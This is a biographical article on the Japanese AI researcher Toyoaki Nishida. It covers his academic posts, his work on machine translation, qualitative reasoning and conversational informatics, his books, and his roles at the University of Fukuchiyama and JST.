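# Toyoaki Nishida: career, research and public roles of a Japanese AI researcher

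## Education, university posts and honours

Toyoaki Nishida (西田豊明) is a Japanese computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and on how people and machines interact. From 1993 to 2020 he was a professor, first at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, then at the University of Tokyo and then at Kyoto University. Since then he has helped run the University of Fukuchiyama, a small public university in northern Kyoto Prefecture. He is notable mainly for making ordinary conversation a research field within AI, long before chatbots were widely used. In fiscal 2010 and 2011 he was also president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's main learned society for the field.

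Nishida calls his field conversational informatics. It combines the study of human conversation, verbal and nonverbal, with building machines that can take part in it. Nishida (2005), in *会話情報学* ("Conversational Informatics"), a paper for the JSAI's annual conference, divided the field into five parts: measuring and analysing conversation, conversational artifacts, the design of environments for conversation, conversational content, and applied systems. He included conversational content because, he reasoned, people both produce and consume content when they talk, and a conversation can itself be worth keeping as content. On that view, recording and reusing conversations is as much a part of the field as building machines that talk. He wanted to draw on cognitive psychology and cultural anthropology as well as computing.

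Many of the machines in this work are embodied conversational agents, which are computer characters or robots that converse using speech together with gaze, gesture or posture. A voice assistant in a loudspeaker does not qualify because it has no body.

### Kyoto, Nara and Tokyo

Nishida received his first degree from the information science department of Kyoto University's Faculty of Engineering in 1977, and his master's degree from the university in 1979. He became an assistant (助手, then the lowest rank of academic staff) in the same faculty in 1980, according to *西田 豊明* (2017), his entry in the Japanese researcher database researchmap. *Program Officer (PO) NISHIDA Toyoaki*, a profile by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder, gives 1984 as the year Kyoto awarded him a doctorate in engineering. Kyoto promoted him to associate professor in 1988.

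In these years he worked on language and qualitative reasoning. His language work included a system for translating English into Japanese and methods for programs to represent meaning. Qualitative reasoning means working out how a physical system behaves from directions and ranges of change instead of exact numbers. Nishida and Shuji Doshita applied it to electronic circuits.

In 1993 he moved to the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, a national university for graduate students only, as a professor of information science. There his research shifted from reasoning by single programs to sharing knowledge between people and programs. With Hideaki Takeda and others, he wrote about a "knowledgeable community", in which software passes knowledge between members, and about ontologies, the agreed vocabularies of concepts needed for this exchange.

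The University of Tokyo appointed him professor in its Graduate School of Engineering in 1999. In 2001 he moved to the university's Graduate School of Information Science and Technology, where the National Institute of Informatics (NII) database of research grants lists him in the Department of Information and Communication Engineering. His Tokyo projects on communities included a network broadcasting system through which members could exchange views and a talking stand-in for an absent member. Nishida called this work social intelligence design, or research on technology that helps groups share knowledge and think together. He dates the start of conversational informatics, the field associated with his Kyoto laboratory, to 2003, when he was still in Tokyo.

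### The Kyoto chair

Nishida returned to Kyoto University in April 2004 as a professor in the Department of Intelligence Science and Technology, Graduate School of Informatics. Researchmap lists his Tokyo post as ending in 2003, which may refer to the Japanese academic year that ended in March 2004, so there may have been no gap between the two posts.

He stayed for sixteen years, longer than in any other post. The publication list on researchmap shows roughly what the laboratory worked on. Some papers are about measuring where people look, how they move their heads and how involved they are in a discussion. Others are about machines, including a quiz-playing character that attends to several users at once and robots that learn behaviour by imitation. A third group covers conversation quantization, which means cutting recorded conversation into small self-contained pieces that can be stored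 and reused. Almost all of this was joint work, with Yasuyuki Sumi, Yukiko Nakano, Yoshimasa Ohmoto, Yasser Mohammad and Hung-Hsuan Huang as recurring co-authors.

His last two universities both made him professor emeritus, an honorary title for retired professors. JST dates the Tokyo title to 2019, fifteen years after he left, and the Kyoto title to 2020, the year he left.

### The University of Fukuchiyama

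The university Nishida joined in 2020 was once a private institution that kept failing to fill its places, and it became public as a form of rescue. A committee member recalled this history in Fukuchiyama City's *評価委員会 議事録概要* (2026), the minutes of the body that evaluates the university for the city. In April 2020 the university added a Faculty of Informatics to its existing Faculty of Regional Management.

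Nishida was the founding dean at the University of Fukuchiyama. Before the opening, the university listed him as professor and dean from April 2020 in the *教員名簿* (staff list) that it filed with the education ministry. Its brochure for applicants also presented him as the future dean, with artificial intelligence as his specialty. JST lists him as professor and dean in 2020, so he took up the posts as planned.

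The faculty had only eighteen full-time staff, including Huang, Nishida's co-author from the Kyoto years. Nishida's teaching was to include regional informatics, the theory of computation and supervision of internships. Students would take four practical courses, from data science to mixed reality, which blends real and computer-generated scenes. They would also work on local problems, from the first survey to a working system. The brochure's examples include disaster response, nursing care and damage by wild animals. This work was very different from that of the research laboratory he had just left, although his interest in communities went back to his time in Nara and Tokyo.

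Nishida became a director and vice president of the University of Fukuchiyama in 2022, according to JST, and was one of its officers by 1 April that year. (A director, 理事, sits on the board of the public corporation that runs the university.) He also remained dean for a time. JST last lists him as dean in 2022, and Hidetoshi Ikeno held that post by April 2024.

Nishida is no longer a professor at the University of Fukuchiyama, although he has continued to describe himself as vice president and professor. JST omits "professor" from its entry for 2024. The university's *役員・委員名簿* (2024), its list of officers for October of that year, gives his title as "vice president" and his colleague Yoshiki Kurata's as "vice president and professor". The two names appear together, so the difference is unlikely to be a careless mistake. The biography in the university's *講師一覧* (2026), a list of lecturers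 for fiscal 2026, includes both the deanship and the professorship among his past posts. He is now director, vice president and head of the university's organisation for regional collaboration.

That organisation, 北近畿地域連携機構, connects the university with towns, firms and schools in the northern Kinki region. It opened in April 2020, and Nishida was its head by fiscal 2023, when he wrote the foreword to the University of Fukuchiyama's annual report on it, *北近畿地域連携機構年次報告書*. In fiscal 2022 the organisation launched an online meeting place for people across the region. The following year it introduced "units", small teams that use the university's staff and facilities for their own projects. One unit aims to reduce schoolteachers' workload, and another looks after a campus building in the town.

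The most detailed results available are for the NEXT unit, which trains people to start businesses. Its 2023 programme ran from August to the following February and required at least 60 hours of classes. All twenty people who enrolled finished. In five teams, they developed business proposals with local companies, for example to make sweets from vegetables that fail grading standards, and presented them on 2 March 2024 at an event that Nishida opened. One crowdfunding campaign succeeded, raising 650,000 yen from 74 supporters. Nishida also taught an optional course called "Entrepreneurship > Common Ground > AI", which sixteen of the twenty took. Common ground, a theme of his later research, is what people in a conversation know and assume each other to know.

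Participants gave the programme close to full marks, but there were only twenty respondents and all had completed it, so the scores are weak evidence of its effect on the region. The enrolment figures are more informative, because the university had justified the programme as a way for working adults to retrain, yet only three people took the course that was compulsory for working adults and closed to everyone else. The organisation acknowledged the shortage in its report.

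Nishida was still a director and vice president in 2026. He attended the board meeting of 27 March as a director, according to the minutes of the University of Fukuchiyama (2026), and Fukuchiyama City recorded him as vice president at the evaluation committee's meeting of 23 July. His duties may have grown since October 2024, when he was responsible for regional contribution and evaluation. In the organisation chart that the University of Fukuchiyama (2026) issued for April 2026, one of the two vice presidents is responsible for research as well. The chart doesn't name them, but Kurata held the other portfolio, academic and general affairs, in 2024, so the wider one is very probably Nishida's. He also still teaches, and the fiscal 2026 NEXT programme lists him for a course on taking AI from practice into business.

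### Program officer at JST

Alongside his university post, Nishida works for JST as a program officer (研究主幹). According to his University of Fukuchiyama biography, the role is in the Strategic International Collaborative Research Program (SICORP), through which JST funds joint projects between Japanese researchers and partners abroad. JST keeps his profile among its pages on cooperation with Canada, which suggests that he works on the Japanese-Canadian part of SICORP, though he may also have duties elsewhere in the programme. He earlier held a separate JST post as supervisor of a research area in CREST, a programme that funds research teams.

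### Awards and fellowships

The prizes listed on researchmap all date from the first half of his career. The JSAI gave him its award for an outstanding paper at the annual conference in 1988, 1989 and 1995, and its main paper award in 1989. These are different honours, and the society's list of prizes, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence award winner*, still separates the Best Paper Award from the Annual Conference Award. In 1990 the Information Processing Society of Japan, the general learned society for computing, gave him an honourable mention (佳作) in its thirtieth-anniversary paper prize.

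Four of the five awards therefore date from his years on the junior staff at Kyoto, and the last from Nara. The entry does not list the titles of the winning papers, and the dates do not identify them, because Nishida was publishing on both language and qualitative reasoning around 1989.

The list of honours ends in 1995, but he may have received others later. The entry dates from November 2017 and still lists him at Kyoto, so it could not include anything from his last years there or from Fukuchiyama. It also omits his JSAI presidency, so its record of offices is incomplete even for the years it covers.

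Nishida's later honours are fellowships, which recognise a body of work, while his earlier prizes were each for a single paper. According to the University of Fukuchiyama, by 2026 he was a fellow of the JSAI, the Information Processing Society of Japan, and the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers. The university does not say when he received the fellowships. The JSAI's rules, published as *Fellow*, limit the title to members with significant achievements in research, in the society's own activities or in related business. As a former president of the society, Nishida could have qualified on more than one of these grounds. He also sits on the boards of two foundations that support research, the Tateisi Science and Technology Foundation and the Hattori Hokokai Foundation.

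## Research papers: from language and circuits to conversational agents

Nishida's papers covered sentences and circuits in the 1980s, communities around 2000, and then face-to-face conversation. His collaborators mostly changed with the subject.

### Machine translation

Nishida began with machine translation, working with Shuji Doshita of Kyoto University's Faculty of Engineering, who remained his main co-author until the early 1990s. Translating between English and Japanese is hard because Japanese puts the verb last and marks each noun's role with a particle after it, and because some English sentences have no natural Japanese counterpart with the same structure. *An Application of Montague Grammar to English-Japanese Machine Translation* (Nishida and Doshita, 1983) gives the example "her arrival makes him happy". An inanimate agent sounds unnatural in Japanese, so the translation has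 to be closer to "he becomes happy because she has arrived".

They translated by way of logic. They started from Montague grammar, in which the logician Richard Montague treated ordinary English as precisely as a formal language. The grammar breaks a sentence into functions and their arguments, and the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts. In symbols, I[f(a, b)] = I[f](I[a], I[b]), where I stands for interpretation. In Montague's theory the interpretations are objects in set theory. Nishida and Doshita replaced them with pieces of Japanese, so that evaluating the formula produced a Japanese sentence. They had already used the grammar in *Hierarchical Meaning Representation and Analysis of Natural Language Documents* (Nishida and Doshita, 1980), but there the end product was a network of concepts.

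For example, to translate "I don't have a book", the program first splits it into "I have a book" and "not", and treats "not" as a function that applies to the rest. It then replaces each English item with an instruction for building Japanese. The instruction for "not" is to take a sentence and add the negative auxiliary *nai*. Finally, the program carries out the instructions. "I have a book" becomes *watashi-wa hon-wo motsu*, and adding *nai* changes the verb to *motanai*.

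Some instructions have conditions attached. "Develop" becomes one Japanese verb if its object is a computer system and another if its object is film.

Nishida and Doshita (1982), in *An English-Japanese Machine Translation System Based on Formal Semantics of Natural Language*, tested a prototype on forty sentences from technical reports and computer manuals. They reported that it translated all forty successfully after three small changes to the English. The translation was not fully automatic, because a person resolved ambiguities while the program analysed the English. They also used "successfully" loosely, since they underlined phrases they considered bad or wrong in their printed sample, the abstract of a paper on the Ethernet computer network. The system's final stage applied rules of thumb to repair output that was unreadable or had the wrong meaning.

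By 1983 the test had grown to 72 sentences from ten texts, but the vocabulary was still small and the program still needed human help with ambiguity. Nishida and Doshita listed two unsolved problems. The first was scope, which the program had to get right before it could translate a sentence containing "may not". In "You may not eat the banana", which refuses permission, "not" applies to "may", while in "it may not be him", "may" applies to "not". The second was that logically equivalent sentences can differ in ways that matter in translation. "He reads and writes English" is logically equivalent to "he reads English and he writes English", but the longer version makes a poor translation.

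The system's main advantage was that it was easy to follow. Each phrase depended only on its parts, so the two researchers could trace an error in the output to the rule that caused it. Today's translation systems learn from large collections of text instead of relying on handwritten rules.

Nishida and Doshita (1986) also surveyed the Japanese industry in *Machine translation* and observed that most systems were general-purpose, partly because Japan had few existing production lines for technical translation that could incorporate a computer.

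### Qualitative reasoning

Nishida and Doshita took up electronic circuits in the mid-1980s, including pulse circuits, where voltages jump instead of changing smoothly. They then moved on to the differential equations that describe such systems. These equations give the rate at which each quantity changes in any given state. If they are nonlinear, there is usually no formula for the system's long-run behaviour, so an engineer has to simulate the system from many starting points and judge from the results how it generally behaves, a judgement Nishida and Doshita wanted to automate.

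Their main article on this, "Qualitative analysis of behavior of systems of piecewise linear differential equations...", appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1995. It is a translation of three papers they published in Japanese in 1991. Nishida and Doshita had already described the approach as a working program, Phase Space eXplorer, in *PSX* (1990).

When a system has two quantities, x and y, each of its states is a point on a plane. The equations give the direction and speed of change at each point. An orbit is a curve that follows these directions, and it represents one possible history of the system. In the long run, an orbit can run off to infinity, approach a fixed point, where nothing changes, or approach a closed loop. A loop that nearby orbits approach is an attracting limit cycle, which corresponds to a steady oscillation. PSX determines which of these outcomes follows from each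 starting point.

PSX takes a piecewise linear system as input, in which the plane is divided into regions and each region has its own linear equations of the form **ẋ** = A**x** + **b**, where A is a constant matrix and **b** a constant vector. The program first divides these regions into cells along certain straight lines that no orbit crosses. The cells have no fixed point in their interior, so every orbit in a cell runs from one place on its border to another, if points at infinity count as part of the border.

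Next, PSX finds where the flow enters and leaves each cell. Along a straight border, the sign of Pu + q gives the direction of crossing, where u is the position on the line and P and q are constants derived from the equations. The expression is linear, so its sign changes at most once, at u = −q/P, and PSX needs only simple arithmetic to divide the whole border into entrances and exits.

Orbits cannot cross, so those that enter a cell side by side also leave it side by side. PSX can record the flow through a cell as a mapping from one stretch of border to another, without calculating the orbits in between. Sometimes more than one mapping fits, because when an orbit touches the border from inside the cell, the border alone does not always show where that orbit entered or left. With one such point there is one possible pattern of flow, with two there are three, with three there are eleven,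 and with seven there are 4,279. One version of PSX lists all the possibilities, and the other runs a numerical calculation to choose between them.

The last step joins the mappings. Suppose that all the orbits crossing a stretch of line I later return to the same line within a finite stretch J that lies strictly inside I. These orbits are then trapped, and because the mapping from I to J is continuous, it must send at least one point back to itself. The orbit through that point is a closed loop. PSX can therefore infer that at least one limit cycle exists and that every orbit crossing the part of I outside J approaches one.

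The Van der Pol equation, a standard model of an oscillator, is a small example. Its curved term is x³ − x, which Nishida and Doshita replaced with three straight pieces that meet at x = −1/2 and x = 1/2:

| Region | Rate of change of x | Rate of change of y |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1/2 | (−2x + y − 2)/c | −x |
| −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 | (2x + y)/c | −x |
| x ≥ 1/2 | (−2x + y + 2)/c | −x |

Here c is a constant between 0 and 1. PSX divides the three regions into ten cells and finds fourteen mappings. It then follows the orbits that leave the right-hand region through the lower part of the line x = 1/2. They cross the middle region, turn in the left-hand region, cross the middle again higher up and return through the right-hand region to the lower part of the line. That part extends downwards without limit, but the orbits all return within a finite section of it. PSX infers that the system ends up oscillating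 from every starting point except the origin, where it stays at rest.

This result applies to the three-piece approximation. The original equation has an attracting limit cycle, but PSX does not prove it. The method also cannot count the cycles inside a trapped band, but Nishida and Doshita thought this mattered little in practice if the band was narrow enough. If J overlaps I without lying inside it, there may or may not be a cycle, and even a numerical simulation cannot always determine which.

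The mappings nevertheless improved on a similar method by Elisha Sacks, who recorded only which border leads to which and so could not tell an inward spiral from an outward spiral or a set of closed loops. The mappings distinguish all three because they also show whether a stretch of border shrinks, grows or stays the same size after one circuit.

The restriction to two quantities was more serious. In three dimensions orbits can pass around each other, so they lose the ordering that makes the method work. In *Generating Quasi-Symbolic Three-Dimensional Flow* (1993), Nishida acknowledged that most automated methods of this kind were limited to two dimensions and tried to extend the analysis to three.

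Other collaborators on this work included Kenji Mizutani, a co-author in 1993, Atsushi Yamada and Susumu Yamasaki. KAKEN's *1991 Fiscal Year Final Research Report Summary* lists Yamada and Yamasaki on the grant for 1990 and 1991. Nishida and Qi Zhao later used qualitative methods to detect inaccurate data and recognise spectral images.

### Shared knowledge and the Public Opinion Channel

At Nara, Nishida worked on the "knowledgeable community", an approach to sharing knowledge through software. His main co-authors on this work were Hideaki Takeda, Michiaki Iwazume, Harumi Maeda and Motoyuki Takaai. A 1995 paper with Takeda and Kenji Iino dealt with communication between programs with different ontologies. With Maeda he tried "weak information structures", a looser approach that links items by association and does not require everyone to use a strict common format. He also worked with Toru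 Ishida and others on mobile digital assistants for people attending an international conference.

The Public Opinion Channel pursued the same aim with larger groups. It came from the Synsophy Project, which Nishida led from April 1998 with government funding. In *Studies on Community Knowledge Creation Support in Knowledge Network Society*, Nishida, Fujihara and colleagues (2001) described it as a broadcasting system that presents topics to community members, collects and summarises their messages, turns these into a programme with a story line and broadcasts it back to them. Their reactions become material for later programmes, and the system keeps the stories in a growing memory.

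The first prototype ran on the web, with bulletin boards for set themes and separate chat rooms. It sorted the bulletin board messages into major and minor categories and inserted them into scripts the researchers had written in advance. A speech synthesiser read the completed script aloud when a related topic came up in a chat. Azechi, Fukuhara and colleagues (2001), in *パブリック・オピニオン・チャンネル* ("Public Opinion Channel"), named the main technical tasks as summarising mixed comments, distinguishing majority from minority opinions and writing the broadcast scripts.

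A later version presented opinions as conversation. In *POC caster* (2002), Hidekazu Kubota, Koji Yamashita and colleagues used an agent that estimated the intention of an opinion from the last word of a sentence, then applied rules to turn the text into dialogue. The last word is useful because the end of a Japanese sentence often shows whether it is a question, a request or a guess. Kubota and Yamashita later joined Nishida in a study, published in 2006, of whether the conversational form helps people understand what they hear.

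The project put social intelligence design into practice. The team combined engineering with social and cognitive psychology to study how groups think and then build technology to suit them. Nishida and colleagues began with two conditions for a knowledge-creating community: objective discussion and respect for minority opinions.

For the first condition, Nishida and colleagues divided information into "dry", the factual content of a discussion, and "wet", which concerns the speaker as a person. They blamed wet information for abusive arguments online, whereas earlier researchers had blamed anonymity. They proposed to filter out wet information with a list of telltale words or by detecting typical patterns of behaviour. At that stage this was a hypothesis, and they still had to collect examples for the filters and run their planned experiment on the model.

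The second condition comes from research on small groups, where a minority view can prompt the majority to think more widely. The Public Opinion Channel was therefore supposed to broadcast valuable minority opinions while keeping out nonsense. Whoever decides which is which has considerable power over the discussion. Nishida and colleagues also defined a community as having no hierarchy, but their first example of a planned use was a class of teachers and students.

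The group also studied how people search the web. Users had difficulty choosing keywords at first but found better ones as they searched. Nishida and colleagues took this as evidence that people create knowledge by trial and error, so a system for sharing it should allow plenty of interaction.

In 2002 the team reported a field test of the Public Opinion Channel with about 450 households. Much of the organisers' work was not technical, such as preparing initial content and drawing up rules for the participants, though they also had to build tools to analyse the logs. Yamashita, Tomohiro Fukuhara and Nishida also evaluated the system at a children's camp. The field test shows that the team could run the system at this scale, but the number of participants is not evidence that the system helps a community create more knowledge.

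### Conversation quantization

The Public Opinion Channel worked with written messages, but much of what people know comes out only when they talk. Nishida used conversation quantization to preserve this knowledge. The researchers recorded a conversation, cut it into "conversation quanta" and stored them in an archive. A person or a conversational agent can then reuse one in a new conversation.

Cutting a conversation into pieces is the delicate part, because a later listener won't know what the speakers were referring to if a piece is too short, and a piece that is too long is hard to find and fit into another conversation.

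Nishida's main partners in this work were Kubota and Yasuyuki Sumi. The 2007 papers listed on researchmap cover the whole sequence, from recording conversations to reusing them. One uses a "conversation quantizer" to record scenes of conversation, and another describes a memory system for long-term storage. A third, whose first author is Go Okamura, is about cutting up and reusing conversations in cars. For example, a passenger's remark about "that building" is useful to the next driver only if the stored piece also identifies the building.

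### Agents and robots

A conversational agent also has to notice how people are behaving, and much of the Kyoto laboratory's later work was about this. Ryo Ishii, Yukiko Nakano and Nishida used people's gaze to estimate how engaged they were in talking to an agent (2013). Yoshimasa Ohmoto led work that used visual and physiological signals to judge whether people were "involved, enjoying and excited". Hung-Hsuan Huang developed the quiz agent with Nishida, Nakano, Aleksandra Cerekovic, Igor Pandzic and others. When several people play, an agent has to keep track of the group as well as the speaker.

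Other studies looked at people's opinions of machines. Yasser Mohammad and Nishida (2015) asked whether people judge a robot's skill at imitation differently after imitating it themselves, a reversal of the usual arrangement in which the robot imitates a person. Stuart Moran, Khaled Bachour and Nishida (2015) studied how people perceive human-like robots that monitor them. Moran and Nishida had previously worked with Keiichi Nakata on a wearable monitoring device and compared British and Japanese attitudes to it.

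Developers now usually build conversational agents around large language models, which compose replies instead of choosing them from prepared scripts. Wording a reply was a central difficulty for the Public Opinion Channel and is much less of one today. An embodied agent still has to decide when to speak and whom to look at, so the laboratory's questions about gaze and engagement remain more relevant than its methods for producing speech.

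## Books written and edited

Nishida lists 23 books published between 1988 and 2022, not counting chapters he contributed to other people's books. He wrote only five of them alone, all in Japanese. His English books are joint works or edited collections, so they are better evidence of whom he could bring together than of his own ideas.

### Japanese textbooks

Nishida's first book, 自然言語処理入門 ("Introduction to Natural Language Processing"), came out in December 1988. Its subtitle describes the goal as a computer that understands language.

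定性推論の諸相 ("Aspects of Qualitative Reasoning") followed in June 1993, the year he moved to Nara. He had written a 52-page chapter on the techniques of qualitative reasoning for a Japanese collection in 1989. Both textbooks appeared late in the research they cover. 人工知能の基礎 ("Foundations of Artificial Intelligence", 1999) covers the whole field of AI.

After that he turned to interaction in his books. He wrote インタラクションの理解とデザイン ("Understanding and Designing Interaction", 2000) alone, and the publisher Iwanami reissued it in 2005. *Dynamic Knowledge Interaction* (2000) was an edited volume in English. In 2002 he and three others, including Kenji Mase, wrote a textbook on software agents for a series by the Information Processing Society of Japan. In 2009 he published a book on social intelligence design with Yasuyuki Sumi and Naohiro Matsumura. Mase, Sumi and Matsumura had contributed to the 2007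 book in which Nishida presented conversational informatics to international readers.

### The 2007 book on conversational informatics

Wiley published Nishida's *Conversational Informatics: An Engineering Approach* in November 2007. The publisher's description defines the field as one that "investigates human behaviour with a view to designing conversational artifacts", meaning agents and robots that can converse with people. By this definition, researchers study people in order to build these systems. Nishida was less strict in an article for an IEEE bulletin that same month, where he described the measurement and modelling of conversation as "driven by scientific interest".

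The book has an introduction by Nishida and twenty chapters in four parts:

| Part | Chapters | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational artifacts | 8 | Humour, emotion and politeness in agents; looking and nodding between people and a robot; giving directions with speech and gesture |
| Conversational contents | 4 | Conversation quantization; automatic slides; filming and editing conversations |
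| Conversational environment design | 3 | Recording conversations with sensors; avatars that reproduce a person's movements; a lecture archive |
| Measurement, analysis and modelling | 5 | Conversations between three people; synchrony in people's movements; online communities |

Nishida's 2005 proposal for the field had a fifth part, applied systems, in which researchers would build conversational environments for real uses and evaluate the field's ideas in them. Several chapters of the book describe working systems and report experiments, but the book has no equivalent part on using such systems outside the laboratory.

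Researchers outside Japan, including Anton Nijholt, Elisabeth André, Candace Sidner and Justine Cassell, wrote seven of the book's eight chapters on artifacts. Yukiko Nakano and Nishida wrote the other. Teams in Japan wrote all the chapters on content and environments, and most of these authors already knew the project well. In his 2005 paper, Nishida had thanked eighteen colleagues for discussions that helped him formulate the field, and fifteen of them wrote or co-wrote chapters in the book.

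In 2005, Nishida had wanted cultural anthropology to be one of the disciplines involved, but it is less visible in the book. The publisher lists the book's disciplines as linguistics, psychology and human-computer interaction.

### Did Nishida found the field?

Nishida says that he "opened up a new field of research called conversational informatics in 2003". The name and the programme do seem to be his, but 2003 is an early date for the field, since he was still proposing in 2005 that researchers try to establish it. He also traced the idea to discussions within a government-funded project he led on media technology for natural communication between people, so it was partly a group's idea.

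Much of Nishida's field came from earlier work on building conversational characters and on the close study of conversation, neither of which he founded. By 2007 he had written that embodied conversational agents had a "relatively long history", which he traced to animated characters and to programs for dialogue in ordinary language. Cassell had co-edited *Embodied Conversational Agents* in 2000. Nishida also counted conversation analysis, an established way of studying how people talk, among the foundations of his field.

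His own contribution was to combine the two with a third interest, keeping conversations, which an engineer who only wanted to build a talking character had no particular reason to do. In *Introduction to Conversational Informatics*, Sumi and Nishida (2006) argued that conversations are worth keeping because the knowledge people share over networks tends to leave out whatever nobody has put into words.

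It is fair to call Nishida the founder of conversational informatics as a named programme, but not of research on machines that converse with speech, gaze and gesture.

### The 2014 book and the turn to data

Seven years later, Nishida, Nakazawa and colleagues (2014) published a second book titled *Conversational Informatics*, with the subtitle *A Data-Intensive Approach with Emphasis on Nonverbal Communication*. They covered the science and technology of "understanding and augmenting conversation in the network age", and wanted technology to convey the wisdom behind a message as well as the message itself.

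The 2007 book collected surveys by many groups. Nishida and three colleagues, all at Kyoto University, wrote the thirteen chapters of the new one, so it represents one university's approach to the field. The co-authors' research fits the subtitle. Yoshimasa Ohmoto studied signs of involvement, Atsushi Nakazawa used reflections on the surface of the eye to estimate where people look, and Yasser Mohammad developed algorithms that find recurring patterns in long series of measurements. Mohammad and Nishida also published the book *Data Mining for Social Robotics* in 2015.

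Nishida was interested in data before 2014. In his 2007 article, he put motion capture and eye tracking ahead of "deep reasoning or planning algorithms" because he wanted to preserve the fine detail of behaviour. He also expected systems developed from recorded conversations to be more robust than those that programmers wrote entirely by hand. At the time, his group was equipping a room at Kyoto to record gaze, movement and speech together. In one session, a participant seemed at first to lead the others from one display to the next. Closer analysis suggested that this person had dropped out of the conversation and that somebody else had started the move.

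In 2007, though, measurement was one of four parts of the field. By 2014 it had become the approach named in the subtitle. This was very different from his work on qualitative reasoning, which started from equations. There are no equations for conversation, so he had to start from recordings.

### Human-harmonized information technology

Nishida edited the two volumes of *Human-Harmonized Information Technology* (2016 and 2017), which report the work of a CREST research area. The first volume covers nine research teams and the second covers eight.

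Yoh'ichi Tohkura founded the area in fiscal 2009 and led it until he died. Nishida succeeded him as supervisor, serving from fiscal 2014 to 2016. JST's final evaluation of the area, *CREST｢共生社会に向けた人間調和型情報技術の構築｣ 研究領域事後評価報告書* (2016), gives the aim as an information environment that understands people's situations, evolves with them and draws out their creativity. JST also wanted new services to improve the quality of life and support elderly people.

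The "convivial society" in the area's full title comes from Tohkura. He divided history into five stages by how people use information: hunting and gathering, agriculture, industry, the information society and finally a convivial society, in which information serves harmony and creativity. Nishida (2017), in *Epilog*, the closing chapter of the second volume, placed an "AI-supported society" between the last two and warned that the transition might be painful.

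Takayuki Kanda's team wanted a mobile robot to work among the public. People in a shopping-mall corridor stop to talk, slow down to look at things and wander off, so the team built a model of how pedestrians behave. The robot could use it to avoid collisions, prevent congestion and escape from children who mistreated it. The team also studied what makes people accept a flyer and applied the results to a robot that handed out flyers. The robot succeeded 87.9% of the time, compared with 40.7% for the average human distributor. In a second trial, the robot gave directions, and 96.6% of visitors rated its service as good.

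These results are striking, but some of the difference may be due to novelty, because a robot with flyers is a rarer sight than a person with flyers. The team's pedestrian model could also predict people's behaviour only where there was less than one person per four square metres, which rules out crowds.

Hiroshi Ishiguro's team worked on *sonzaikan*, the feeling that another person is present. Telenoid, a remotely operated robot, has only minimal human features so that users can project onto it their own image of the person they are talking to. Hugvie, a human-shaped cushion that works as a phone, is based on the same idea. JST reported that the team had started a care service with Telenoid and that a Kyoto company was selling Hugvie. In fiscal 2014 the work moved into ERATO, another JST programme. Most research projects don't lead to a service and a product on sale, though neither shows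 how much the devices help their users.

Two smaller results are closer to Nishida's own subject. Tatsuya Kawahara's team studied conversations around research posters and could predict the next speaker at about 70% of turn changes by combining information about gaze with backchannels, the short responses such as "uh-huh" that listeners make. In a controlled experiment on teaching, Kazuo Hiraki's team found that a one-second delay in presenting an image significantly lowered imitation scores. Both results suggest that a machine needs good timing to converse well.

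JST gave the area its highest praise, rating it "particularly excellent" overall, and counted 1,308 papers and 113 patent applications. It is unclear how much of this to credit to Nishida, because all seventeen teams had started by fiscal 2011, under Tohkura, after a selection that accepted fewer than one application in ten. JST had also judged the results very high by international standards before Nishida took over, in its mid-term evaluation, *CREST「共生社会に向けた人間調和型情報技術の構築」 研究領域中間評価報告書* (2013). In the final evaluation, JST credited him with carrying on Tohkura's intentions and running the area well, which seems about right.

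Later funding is weaker evidence, because JST had chosen researchers it considered among the best in Japan, and many of them would probably have won large grants anyway. In JST's follow-up study, *CREST研究領域「共生社会に向けた人間調和型情報技術の構築」 追跡評価報告書* (2022), the evaluators counted 66 later grants of at least 10 million yen to the team leaders.

In the closing chapter, Nishida wrote that the teams had so far worked only at the level of perception, and that the next step was to deal with meaning and context. He proposed "companion agents", which would need common ground with their users. Each would support one person over many years, and so depend on trust in a way that an assistant does not.

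### Why AI cannot converse

Nishida's most recent book is AIが会話できないのはなぜか: コモングラウンドがひらく未来 (2022), which translates as "Why can't AI converse? The future that common ground opens up". He had developed the reasoning behind his answer, common ground, over the previous five years.

In the abstract of his keynote to the JSAI's 2018 conference, Nishida argued that society can get the full benefit of AI only if people and AI have a shared base that both can rely on. Both have to understand what is in it, and every member of society should be able to add their own thoughts and feelings. Conversation is the obvious way to build it because everybody already knows how to converse, but this is difficult because so much of a conversation is implicit.

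Nishida (2020) summarized his team's work at RIKEN, a national research institute, in *人とAIのコミュニケーションチーム* ("Human-AI Communication Team"). He treated conversation as the continual updating of common ground, in which whatever the participants come to share becomes a premise for what they say next. In 2017 he had put more weight on what people must share beforehand, such as a culture and a human body, although he already allowed for an imagined scene that they build up as they talk. The later account makes it clearer why a machine might get lost halfway through a conversation that began well. The team tried to represent the updating of common ground as structured data and to let users experience it from different viewpoints, as an interactive drama.

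In an example from Nishida's 2007 article, a visiting lecturer wants to connect a laptop to the projector, and a colleague points and says, "Here is the switch." The words are useless without the colleague's pointing and gaze. Switch locations differ between rooms, and the order of steps varies slightly. A few regular users know all this, but keeping written instructions up to date takes too much work, so newcomers have to ask. A machine that lacks this knowledge and cannot follow the pointing is at a greater disadvantage than the newcomer.

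Nishida wrote the book before ChatGPT was available to the public. The technology writer Mariko Sakai (酒井麻里子) dates OpenAI's announcement of the service to 1 December 2022, Japanese time. Within months, Nishida was teaching with it. The outline of his business course at the University of Fukuchiyama, *起業＞コモングラウンド＞AI*, lists eight sessions, ending with exercises and presentations, and requires students to register for ChatGPT in advance. The course was meant to teach them to handle generative AI and use it to plan a business, with common ground as the central idea. He evidently did not think the new systems had made common ground obsolete, although the outline does not argue the point.

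Taken literally, the book's title is out of date. In 2026 chatbots converse fluently on almost any subject, refer back to what the user said earlier and usually interpret incomplete questions correctly. Their success also counts against Nishida's premise, stated in 2017, that even immense amounts of data from the internet are useless unless somebody organises them and associates them with the given situation. Developers have since trained language models on immense amounts of text that nobody had organised in this way, and the models acquired a great deal of the background knowledge that people take for granted in conversation.

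The part of the premise about the situation has held up better. A chatbot can explain how projectors generally work and ask which model the lecturer has. With a camera, it may be able to find the switch. But it cannot learn the peculiarities of a particular lecture room if the regular users have never recorded them. The problem is more a lack of information than of conversational ability, and Nishida's recorded conversations were meant to supply that information.

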